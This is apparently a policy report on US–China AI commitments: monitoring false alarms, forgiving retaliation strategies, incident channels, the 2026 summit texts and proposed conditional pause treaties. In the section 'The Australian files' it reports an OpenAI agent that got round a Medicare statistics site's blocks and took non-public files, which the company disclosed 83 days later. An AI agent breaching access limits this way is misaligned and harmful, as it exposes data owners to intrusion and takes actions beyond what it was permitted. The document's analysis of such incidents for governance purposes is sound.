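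Accounts differ on how clear the evidence was at first. Smith reports that within about an hour, computers at an international monitoring centre in Virginia had ruled out the test site. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), from NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, says the centre's initial analysis suggested the event could have been on land and resembled an explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent* explains that with data from only one or two stations, the area of uncertainty could cover much of the island and the sea around it.

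The correction came much more slowly than the accusation. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was at sea, but the American intelligence committee did not back down until early September. The CIA (1997) said on 4 November that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, though it still could not say whether the event was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. By then Russia had demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL (1997).

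Russia had been carrying out weapons experiments at the site, but said they involved no nuclear fission. The United States did similar experiments in Nevada that summer and rejected a proposal to let international observers watch. AI developers could cause the same confusion if they prepared a data centre for permitted work and a rival thought they were about to exceed the cap.

The American accusation that China carried out a secret nuclear test in June 2020 may be even harder to settle. The evidence is a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site. A senior State Department official saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion, but a NORSAR scientist told NPR that the signal was weak and came from only one station, so it could have been natural (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*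 (2026)).

The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), says its network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It recorded two events, 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to determine the cause. A country can also muffle a test by holding it in a large underground cavity. Liang cites an estimate that this reduces the apparent size of a test in rock by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion could then look like one of 8 to 15 tons.

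A ban on nuclear tests above 500 tonnes would be easier to enforce than a ban on all tests, but it would allow some militarily useful ones. A total ban produces more accusations that nobody can settle. Negotiators would face the same choice with a cap on AI training runs, since a stricter cap restrains more but makes cheating harder to detect.

Governments can get better evidence if both sides want it. The test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it takes effect, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Kommersant, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that American officials have proposed radiation and seismic sensors in confidential talks with China. According to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, Chinese officials first raised the idea of mutual visits, at least to nuclear laboratories. These talks are informal, but they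 could be a model for visits to AI data centres.

### How quickly do false alarms accumulate?

Suppose countries A and B both cap their training runs and check on each other every month. Both keep the cap, but each wrongly sees a breach in 5% of months, independently of the other. The chance that neither sees one in a given month is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The chance of 24 such months in a row is 0.9025²⁴, or about 8.5%. If a single false alarm ends the arrangement, it is more likely than not to collapse within seven months.

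One remedy is to respond only if the same country sees a breach in two or more months in a row. The table also shows how long a real breach would then go unanswered.

| Alarms in a row before responding | Chance of two years without a mistaken response | Average wait if a breach always sets off the alarm | Average wait if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 1 month | 2 months |
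| 2 | 90% | 2 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 99.5% | 3 months | 14 months |

Waiting for a second alarm delays the response by only one month if breaches are easy to see, but by four months on average if half of all checks miss them. Four months could be too long if a lead of a few months is valuable.

The second alarm is also weaker evidence of cheating if both alarms have the same cause. A factory that looks like a secret data centre in May will probably look like one in June. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring the next month, the chance of two years without a mistaken response falls from 90% to about 54%. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a visit to a site that looked suspicious in a satellite image.

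If cheating is rare, most single alarms will be false. Suppose B has a 1% chance of cheating in any month, and A's alarm goes off in 90% of months with a breach and 5% of months without one. An alarm then has only about a 15% chance of being correct. Two independent alarms in a row would raise this to about 77% if a breach lasted both months.

### Why does strict retaliation break down?

Two countries could also respond to a breach without ending the arrangement. Under tit-for-tat, each starts by holding back and then each month copies what it thinks the other did the month before. This works well if neither makes mistakes. In the race described earlier, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone.

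If A wrongly thinks B raced in March, A races in April. B responds by racing in May, while A holds back because B held back in April. A answers by racing in June, and the two keep alternating. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this as a deadlock that two tit-for-tat players have little hope of escaping. Each country's payoff alternates between 4 and 0, so it averages 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

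Another false alarm during this sequence makes both countries race in the same month. If false alarms are the only kind of mistake, both then race permanently, because neither ever sees the other hold back. With a 5% false-alarm rate, they reach this point after about two and a half years on average. If the countries are as likely to mistake racing for restraint as the reverse, an error can restore cooperation, but in the long run both cooperate only a quarter of the time and still average 2. Rarer mistakes delay the decline without preventing it, which is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at very low levels of noise.

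Molander showed that some unconditional generosity fixes this without exposing a player to exploitation. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a similar rule by simulating competition among many strategies. Their generous version of tit-for-tat always returns cooperation but randomly forgives some apparent breaches.

With these payoffs, A can forgive up to two thirds of B's breaches without giving B a reason to cheat, provided A sees them all. Let g be the share A forgives. If B races for one month, it gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If B then goes back to holding back, A races the next month with probability 1 − g, and B loses 3 if A does. B gains nothing overall if 3(1 − g) is at least 1, so g can be at most two thirds. If B races every month, it averages 4g + (1 − g), or 1 + 3g, which is no more than 3 under the same limit.

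If both countries forgive two thirds of apparent breaches and the false-alarm rate is 5%, each ends up racing in only about 2.4% of months. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, also found that generous strategies did well in a computer tournament with noise, while tit-for-tat did poorly. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who take turns and found that a strategy called Forgiver, which retaliates once and then tries to resume cooperation, was successful. A government could do this more easily than forgiving at random.

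### Does forgiveness invite small violations?

Forgiving two thirds of breaches leaves no margin for error. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 4, A can safely forgive at most one third, close to the 30% that Frozen Evolution gives for Nowak and Sigmund's rule. At 6, A cannot safely forgive any breach unless its retaliation lasts longer than a month. If racing alone is worth 4 but A notices only half of B's breaches, the limit is again one third, because B gets away with the other half. A country that monitors its rival badly has more need to forgive, because it makes more mistakes, but can safely forgive less.

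Predictable forgiveness is also easy to exploit. A player using tit for two tats retaliates only after two breaches in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* says this strategy copes better with noise than tit-for-tat and still resists exploitation, but it resists exploitation only by some opponents. A rival that raced every other month would never face retaliation and would get an average payoff of 3.5 instead of 3. It could spread a training run over those alternate months, since developers can save a partly trained model and continue later. The rule of waiting for two alarms has the same weakness.

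People seem to notice what a lenient opponent lets them get away with. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies*, 41 West German adolescents played against a computer that used one of two partly random versions of tit-for-tat. Their cooperation varied as theory predicted for self-interested players, but those who got a hint about the computer's strategy cooperated more, even when it was against their interests.

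Negotiators can allow for some small violations when they set a pledge's cap. If the pledge ignores anything less than 10% over the cap, the real cap is 10% higher, so they can set the official number lower to compensate. A and B could also keep a running total of small excesses, so that neither could repeat the same minor breach indefinitely. If B commits a larger breach, A could permit itself one training run of the same size instead of abandoning the cap.

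Disputes over other issues make forgiveness more necessary but also harder. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that players need to forgive more when events in one game affect how they act in another. The United States and China are also in conflict over chips, trade and Taiwan, and a new export control could easily make an ambiguous data centre look more threatening.

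### The Australian files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine. The site holds statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent got round the site's blocks and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

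Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline of the breach from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that an Australian agency uses for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

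Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). He initially said the agent might have interacted with three other websites. The deputy prime minister later called that activity entirely normal, but the documents show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three bodies.

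Australia and the United States are allies, so the Australian government could treat this as a company's failure. If a Chinese ministry had instead found an American company's agent on its server in June and heard nothing until September, it would have had good reason to suspect an American intelligence operation. A denial from the US government would have helped little, because it would deny a secret operation too. If the company had not yet told the government, American officials might also have denied something that later turned out to be true.

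### What could an incident channel settle?

The US–China channel for AI incidents could help establish facts. In the Australian case, OpenAI described how its agent had got into the server, what it had read and a small test file it had created there. A rival that received such a message could look for the file and compare the account with its own records. It could also learn whether the agent was still running and whom to contact.

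The channel could not prove what the US or Chinese government had intended. The accused side would supply most of the evidence and could leave out other intrusions. It would also have reasons to withhold detailed records, which might reveal what its models can do and which weaknesses they have found in the rival's systems. An outside investigator could help if both governments granted access to the records.

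A channel between governments cannot transmit what a company has not found or reported. A rule requiring companies to report within three days would have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but none of the 54 days before the record. To shorten the 54-day delay, companies would have to monitor their running agents more closely. A named official on duty at each end of the channel could shorten the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

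The Australian breach would not have violated any of the three promises in the table. It involved no forbidden training run or research, and OpenAI had not released the agent to the public. A rival might still treat such an incident as proof of bad faith and abandon its own cap. To discourage this, a pledge could say that an incident does not count as a violation if the responsible government reports it within ten days of the company finding it. This would give companies and governments a reason to disclose mistakes early, though a government could abuse the rule by reporting a deliberate intrusion as an accident.

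## What have the United States and China promised each other on AI?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks about AI, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US treasury secretary says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. None of these promises formally depends on what the other side does, and none limits how capable an AI system either country may build.

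### Talks and resolutions, 2023–24

In November 2023, the United States and China joined about two dozen other governments in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the current dialogue to that meeting.

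The officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and they published no joint statement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the meeting stalled. They advise both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials next time, and to keep export controls off the agenda.

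In 2024, each country also led a resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly and co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted in March, called on states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It left out military AI. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, called for more help for developing countries to build their own AI. It also favoured an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China can read as a criticism of American chip controls.

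Neither resolution is binding, and co-sponsoring them required little of either country. The United States could say that Chinese surveillance systems violate the March resolution, and China could say that tighter chip controls violate the July one. But the resolutions created no procedure for deciding who is right, and both countries carried on much as before.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' accounts of the meeting described this in nearly the same words. Xi's affirmation was a surprise because China had declined two months earlier to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

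The United States had already promised, in its 2022 nuclear review, to keep a human involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had taken a similar position. In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same statement. China did so six months later, even though the American promise was unconditional and the United States had held nothing back to offer in exchange.

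The promise was easy to match, though, since no leader wants to give that decision to a machine. It also covers only the decision itself, so software could still interpret radar warnings, recommend targets and leave a president with a few minutes to approve. A system that could launch weapons by itself would clearly break the promise. But neither country will show the other its command software, so a rival would probably learn of such a system only from a spy or an accident.

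### The two texts of September 2026

Official talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Some Chinese experts had wanted this for months. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official talks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

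On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. They discussed a way to notify each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Four days later, Trump hosted Xi at the White House.

The United States and China published separate lists of outcomes from the summit instead of a joint statement. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes its passages on AI. China published its list the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the English version.

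| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

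The sentences are otherwise so similar that officials very likely agreed on them in advance. The names differ because Trump wanted a new term and China kept using "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The difference is harmless as long as the US government uses its term for AI in general. But elsewhere the term means AI far more capable than people, so a future American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that the channel covers only such systems. The Chinese text rules out that claim, but it is not an American commitment.

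The dates could also have caused a small dispute, because an exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. The Chinese-language list is slightly stricter still, because it includes a promise to hold the next "dialogue", not just the next exchange, in November.

A bigger gap is that neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points this out about the fact sheet, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American hospital's records and the company finds out two months later. China could report the breach through the channel, write to the hospital, or keep quiet. None of these would break its promise,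 because it has agreed to help set up a channel but not to use it.

The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China's premier, Li Qiang, had called in July 2025 for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, includes Li's remark in its collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

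Trump did not want much from the summit. Shortly before it, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### Has the dialogue met?

The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one, probably the September meeting in New York. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue under Trump. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported candid and constructive exchanges as part of trade consultations.

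It is less clear whether a session took place in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders discussing AI but mention no separate meeting of officials. The Korea Times had taken the November date to mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the governments kept to the date without a working session.

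Trump and Xi also launched the work of the new Board of Trade at the September summit. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If AI officials had held a formal session, one of the governments would probably have announced that too.

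The United States and China may lack suitable institutions as well as goodwill. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can test AI models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. In the United States, the work has fallen to the treasury secretary, who also handles tariffs and soybeans.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with no negotiation, including over a cap. The exchange could still help the two governments agree on one later, because comparing their tests would make it easier to agree on when a system had become dangerous.

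### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and what they agreed about AI depends on who is describing it.

Bessent gave the most specific account, on American television the next day, but he described the agreement on military AI in three different ways. According to The Straits Times, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

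The three versions are different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets. This satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first because the drones then make military decisions without anyone's involvement. Whether it breaks the middle version depends on whether a single drone strike is a major action. The last version would require almost no change, since commanders already decide when to launch major operations, while the first would restrict weapons that both armed forces want.

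No written statement settles which version applies. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he warned, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would then technically be involved in every decision but have little influence over it.

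The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Xinhua report in Global Times. This is a recommendation, and it isn't specifically about armed forces. The Straits Times noted that China's summary of the talks also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xi may have told Trump exactly what Bessent reported, or Bessent may have described a familiar Chinese phrase as a military agreement.

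Trump gave a third account, telling reporters that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). When NBC asked what the minimum safeguards would be, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions (Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

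Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did adopt a written four-point declaration that day. Realitatea lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the UN, but not AI. Russia's presence may explain the omission, since the AI talks are between the United States and China alone.

### How firm are the promises?

| Promise | Does it depend on the rival? | What does it cost? | Can the rival check it? | What would break it? |
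|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions, 2024 | No | Almost nothing | Partly | Unclear; no one judges |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | Little; both wanted it anyway | Hardly at all | A system that could launch without a human decision |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Both have to attend | Officials' time | Yes | Refusing to meet |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Not formally | Little to set up, more to use | Its existence, yes; full reporting, no | Refusing to set it up |
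| Humans in major military operations, 2026 | Not as Bessent describes it | Depends on the version | Hardly at all | Depends on the version |
| Joint guardrails, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing yet |

Anyone can see whether the two countries hold their AI dialogue, but holding it does not make either country's AI safer. The nuclear promise is much more important, but neither country could confirm that the other was keeping it.

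The incident channel is the most likely of these to become conditional in practice. If the United States reports three embarrassing accidents in a year and hears nothing from China, American officials will reasonably ask why they should report a fourth. The governments could prevent this by agreeing on a short list of incidents that each must report regardless of what the other does, such as any intrusion by an AI agent into the other's military or hospital networks.

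### The climate announcement of 2014

The United States and China have made parallel promises before, with better results. On 12 November 2014, after about nine months of quiet negotiation, Xi and President Barack Obama announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States said it intended to cut its emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025. China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and would try to reach the peak earlier. It also aimed to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

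Neither country made its target conditional on the other's. The announcement was not a signed treaty, but it was a joint text, so both governments had at least committed to the same words. Each almost certainly found its target easier to announce because the other was announcing one too. For years, opponents of climate action in each country had pointed to the other as a reason to wait.

Diplomats widely credit the announcement with easing the way to the Paris Agreement in December 2015, by which time more than 180 countries had submitted plans. Governments' 2013 decision to have each country write its own plan also helped, as did the rapidly falling cost of solar power. The announcement showed that the two largest emitters would use this new system. In September 2016 they joined the agreement on the same day, which helped it take effect that November.

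Parallel targets can still look unequal. Mitch McConnell, the leader of the Senate Republicans, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years while American states bore the cost of new rules. He exaggerated, since the White House estimated that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new non-fossil power by 2030, close to the total US generating capacity at the time. But an American cut in emissions is hard to compare with a later Chinese peak, and the US president had to defend that comparison at home.

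Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and by 2025 American emissions were only about a fifth below the 2005 level, well short of the target. China did not abandon its own promises in response, and it reached its 20% share about five years early. If China's target had formally depended on the American one, Beijing would have had an excuse to drop it. But the lack of a condition also meant that the United States could leave without China doing less in response.

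China had other reasons to keep its 2014 climate pledge, including dirty air and a profitable solar industry. A country would have fewer such reasons to keep a promise to limit AI training. The 2014 announcement also included numbers and dates that outsiders could check against published statistics, while the two countries' statements on AI include none. In an AI equivalent, both countries might announce on the same day, in the same words, that each intends to test every model above a certain size before release, starting in January 2028.

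### The case for mirrored declarations

Two presidents can issue matching statements within days, and no legislature has to ratify them. An American president who could not get an AI treaty through the Senate could still make such a statement, and so could a Chinese leader who did not want to seem to accept American rules. Each country makes its own promise, so neither appears to be the junior partner. That matters to Beijing, which lists equal sovereignty among its principles for the relationship. Separate promises also avoid the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

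Separate texts also let negotiators leave minor disagreements unsettled. If the two sides had needed to agree on one document in September, they might have spent the summit arguing over the term "super intelligence". Instead, Trump could tell Americans that Xi liked the term, and China could avoid contradicting him.

Easy promises may also build some trust for harder ones. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that the two sides may want to start with something relatively easy to show results. He had farm trade in mind, though, and counted AI among the contentious subjects. The experiments with small, frequent steps give this idea some support, but their players could see what the others had contributed, while officials who only exchange views learn much less about each other.

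### Does each side keep its own meaning?

The strongest evidence against mirrored declarations is that the September texts from both capitals use the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In May, the two countries had agreed to base their relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

According to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then explained that fairness includes not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages", and that reciprocity means equal sovereignty, with no hierarchy between the two countries. The Chinese word for reciprocity, *duideng*, suggests equal standing as much as an exchange of favours.

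American officials clearly mean something else. Bessent talks about reciprocity while complaining about the trade deficit, and he said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Trump said the day after Xi's visit ended that he did not want to integrate AI development with China and wanted to preserve the American advantage. The United States was already violating the agreed basis of the relationship as Wang defined it, but not as the United States did.

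A promise can fail even if both sides state it clearly and in the same words. In September 2015, Obama and Xi each announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The next year, the security company FireEye reported far fewer intrusions by groups based in China, though the decline had begun before the pledge. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. China denied this, and the two governments had no agreed way to determine who was behind an attack. Any promise about AI agents would face the same problem.

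Statements are also easy to abandon. A later president could ignore Bessent's account of a conversation, whereas leaving a treaty would require withdrawing from it openly. China could also say that it had never agreed to Bessent's wording.

### What might Miami add?

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that, by China's account of the Shenzhen talks, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Trump did not say when the two governments would negotiate the AI guardrails. Trade is more urgent, because the current truce over tariffs and export restrictions expires on 10 January 2027. The G20 is unlikely to produce limits on AI, since the United States has asked it not to govern the technology, according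 to Stan. Any new promise is more likely to come from the two leaders alone.

The two governments could make progress without conceding anything new by publishing the same sentence about the role of humans in major military operations. Each could then see which of Bessent's three versions the other accepts. If China refused, the United States would learn that the agreement was weaker than Bessent had claimed.

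## Which AI pauses and treaties would start only once rivals join?

Most proposals for an AI pause need both the United States and China to work, but few make their membership a formal condition. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest to doing so. Two draft treaties against superintelligence would bind their members but don't specify who must join before they take effect. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants countries to stop immediately and recruit others afterwards. These choices determine who bears the risk if a rival stays out.

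### A treaty with two conditions

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It has a participation condition, because they think it would be effective only if the United States and China both belonged. It also has a capability condition, under which government AI safety institutes would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, at intervals during its development. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that work on it paused.

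Unacceptable risk covers loss of human control, other malfunctions and malicious use, such as help with making weapons. But the pause applies only to the model that caused concern, so a finding against an American model wouldn't by itself stop a Chinese developer.

A treaty that relies on national testers could slow one country more than the other if its testers were stricter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept one another's results. China has no single official institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work. If American testers halted a model and Chinese testers passed an equally dangerous one, both countries could claim to have followed the treaty, but only the United States would have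 slowed down. Joint testing would reduce this risk, but each country would have to show its rival its most advanced systems.

The tests are also an uncertain trigger. Britain's institute has acknowledged that they can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the paper discusses, points out that a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with this kind of task. A rival would find that evidence harder to dismiss, but the developer could keep training while the trial ran.

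Scholefield, Martin and Barten want testers to be convinced that a model's risks are acceptable, but they explicitly require a pause only if testers find the risks unacceptable. They don't specify what happens if testers are unsure. One remedy, which they allow but don't require, is to make the developer prove that the risk is below a set level.

They also do not specify the amount of computation at which testing would begin. The proposals they review set thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. A lower threshold covers developers in more countries, so the treaty would need more members to work.

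### Two drafts with no starting condition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets deadlines that run from the day it takes effect. For example, members must register their large clusters of AI chips and move them into declared sites within 120 days. But none of its 15 articles specifies which countries, or how many, must ratify it before it takes effect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't specify this either. Both texts are illustrations, and negotiators would have to add this condition.

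In practice, MIRI's draft could hardly operate unless both the United States and China joined. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and give written approval before any medium-sized training run. The two countries would also be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which runs the agreement by consensus. If the United States ratified alone, China would have no reason to send the inspectors whose approval American developers would need.

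Consensus also lets each power obstruct enforcement against itself, because the council has to agree before inspectors can visit a suspicious site. China, for example, could block a visit to a Chinese data centre. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a majority of a 15-member council would approve inspections. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and members would elect the other ten. Neither China nor the United States could block an inspection alone, which would make cheating riskier but might also make them less willing to join.

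Both drafts use trade to attract other countries. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while non-members normally could not buy chips or the equipment to make them. Under MIRI's draft, non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though according to its commentary, members could withdraw this access too. Taiwan could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

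If any country, member or not, kept working towards superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then with sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. These powers might deter a smaller country, but they are a poor substitute for American or Chinese consent, because an attack by one power on the other's data centres could start a war. The lack of a starting condition is therefore dangerous, since a group of countries could bring the If Anyone Builds It treaty into force without China and then claim the right to attack Chinese data centres.

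MIRI's researchers also sketch how the two powers might approach an agreement in stages, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Their governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before major training runs.
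3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. If they succeed, the world builds it safely.

The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026 resemble parts of the second stage, although they don't include its promise about cyberattacks. But in the scenario, completing one stage doesn't trigger the next, so each government could complete the easy steps and stop there without breaking its word. Negotiators could make each step depend on the last. For example, both governments could give notice of large training runs for a year, then begin trial inspections if neither had failed to report a run.

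### Stopping first

PauseAI wants individual countries to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It directs this call especially at the United States, where nearly all the leading AI companies are based. But it doesn't expect any country to risk its competitive advantage for long while others continue, so it also calls for a treaty that every UN member signs.

This is close to a step-down promise, except that PauseAI doesn't specify how long the first country should wait or what would entitle it to resume. A government that followed the advice would have to decide both. With a fixed period, rivals would know how long they had to respond. An open-ended pause would look more generous, but domestic opponents could demand its end from the first week.

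*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China, then the EU. PauseAI doesn't ask for a treaty to wait for all 193 UN members, which would probably prevent it from ever starting. But PauseAI's threshold for a pause, the level of GPT-4, has become more demanding. Developers have released many stronger systems since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a pause at that level would now stop them from training replacements for products they already sell.

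AI companies have tried going first on a smaller scale. In September 2026, two months after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match it.

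Anthropic's promise was unconditional, so it would have applied even if OpenAI had done nothing. OpenAI's response suggests that one company's commitment can lead a rival to match it, at least when matching requires little sacrifice. But a company can host evaluators and still train models as fast as before, so this is weak evidence that a rival would match a cap. The September announcements also don't show that either company has carried out its promise. Better evidence of that would be a named evaluator with a start date, a published list of what the evaluator may examine, and published findings that the company would rather have kept private.

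Coordinating the pace would be harder, because each company would have to give up some speed. Competition regulators could also treat an agreement among rivals to delay products as collusion. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower arrangement. A developer that discovered dangerous capabilities in a model would pause some of its work, and other developers would be told and pause related work. They would all resume only once they had adequate safeguards.

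The table compares what would have to happen under each proposal before anyone stopped.

| Proposal | Must both the US and China join first? | What would cause a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | They must belong for it to be effective | Testers find an unacceptable risk in a model |
| MIRI's draft | Not formally, but it could hardly operate otherwise | Entry into force, for training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
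| If Anyone Builds It treaty | No | Entry into force, for training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| PauseAI | No, but it wants a global treaty to follow | A government's own decision |
| Amodei's essay | No for evaluators; yes for a global slowdown | Agreement among companies, then governments |

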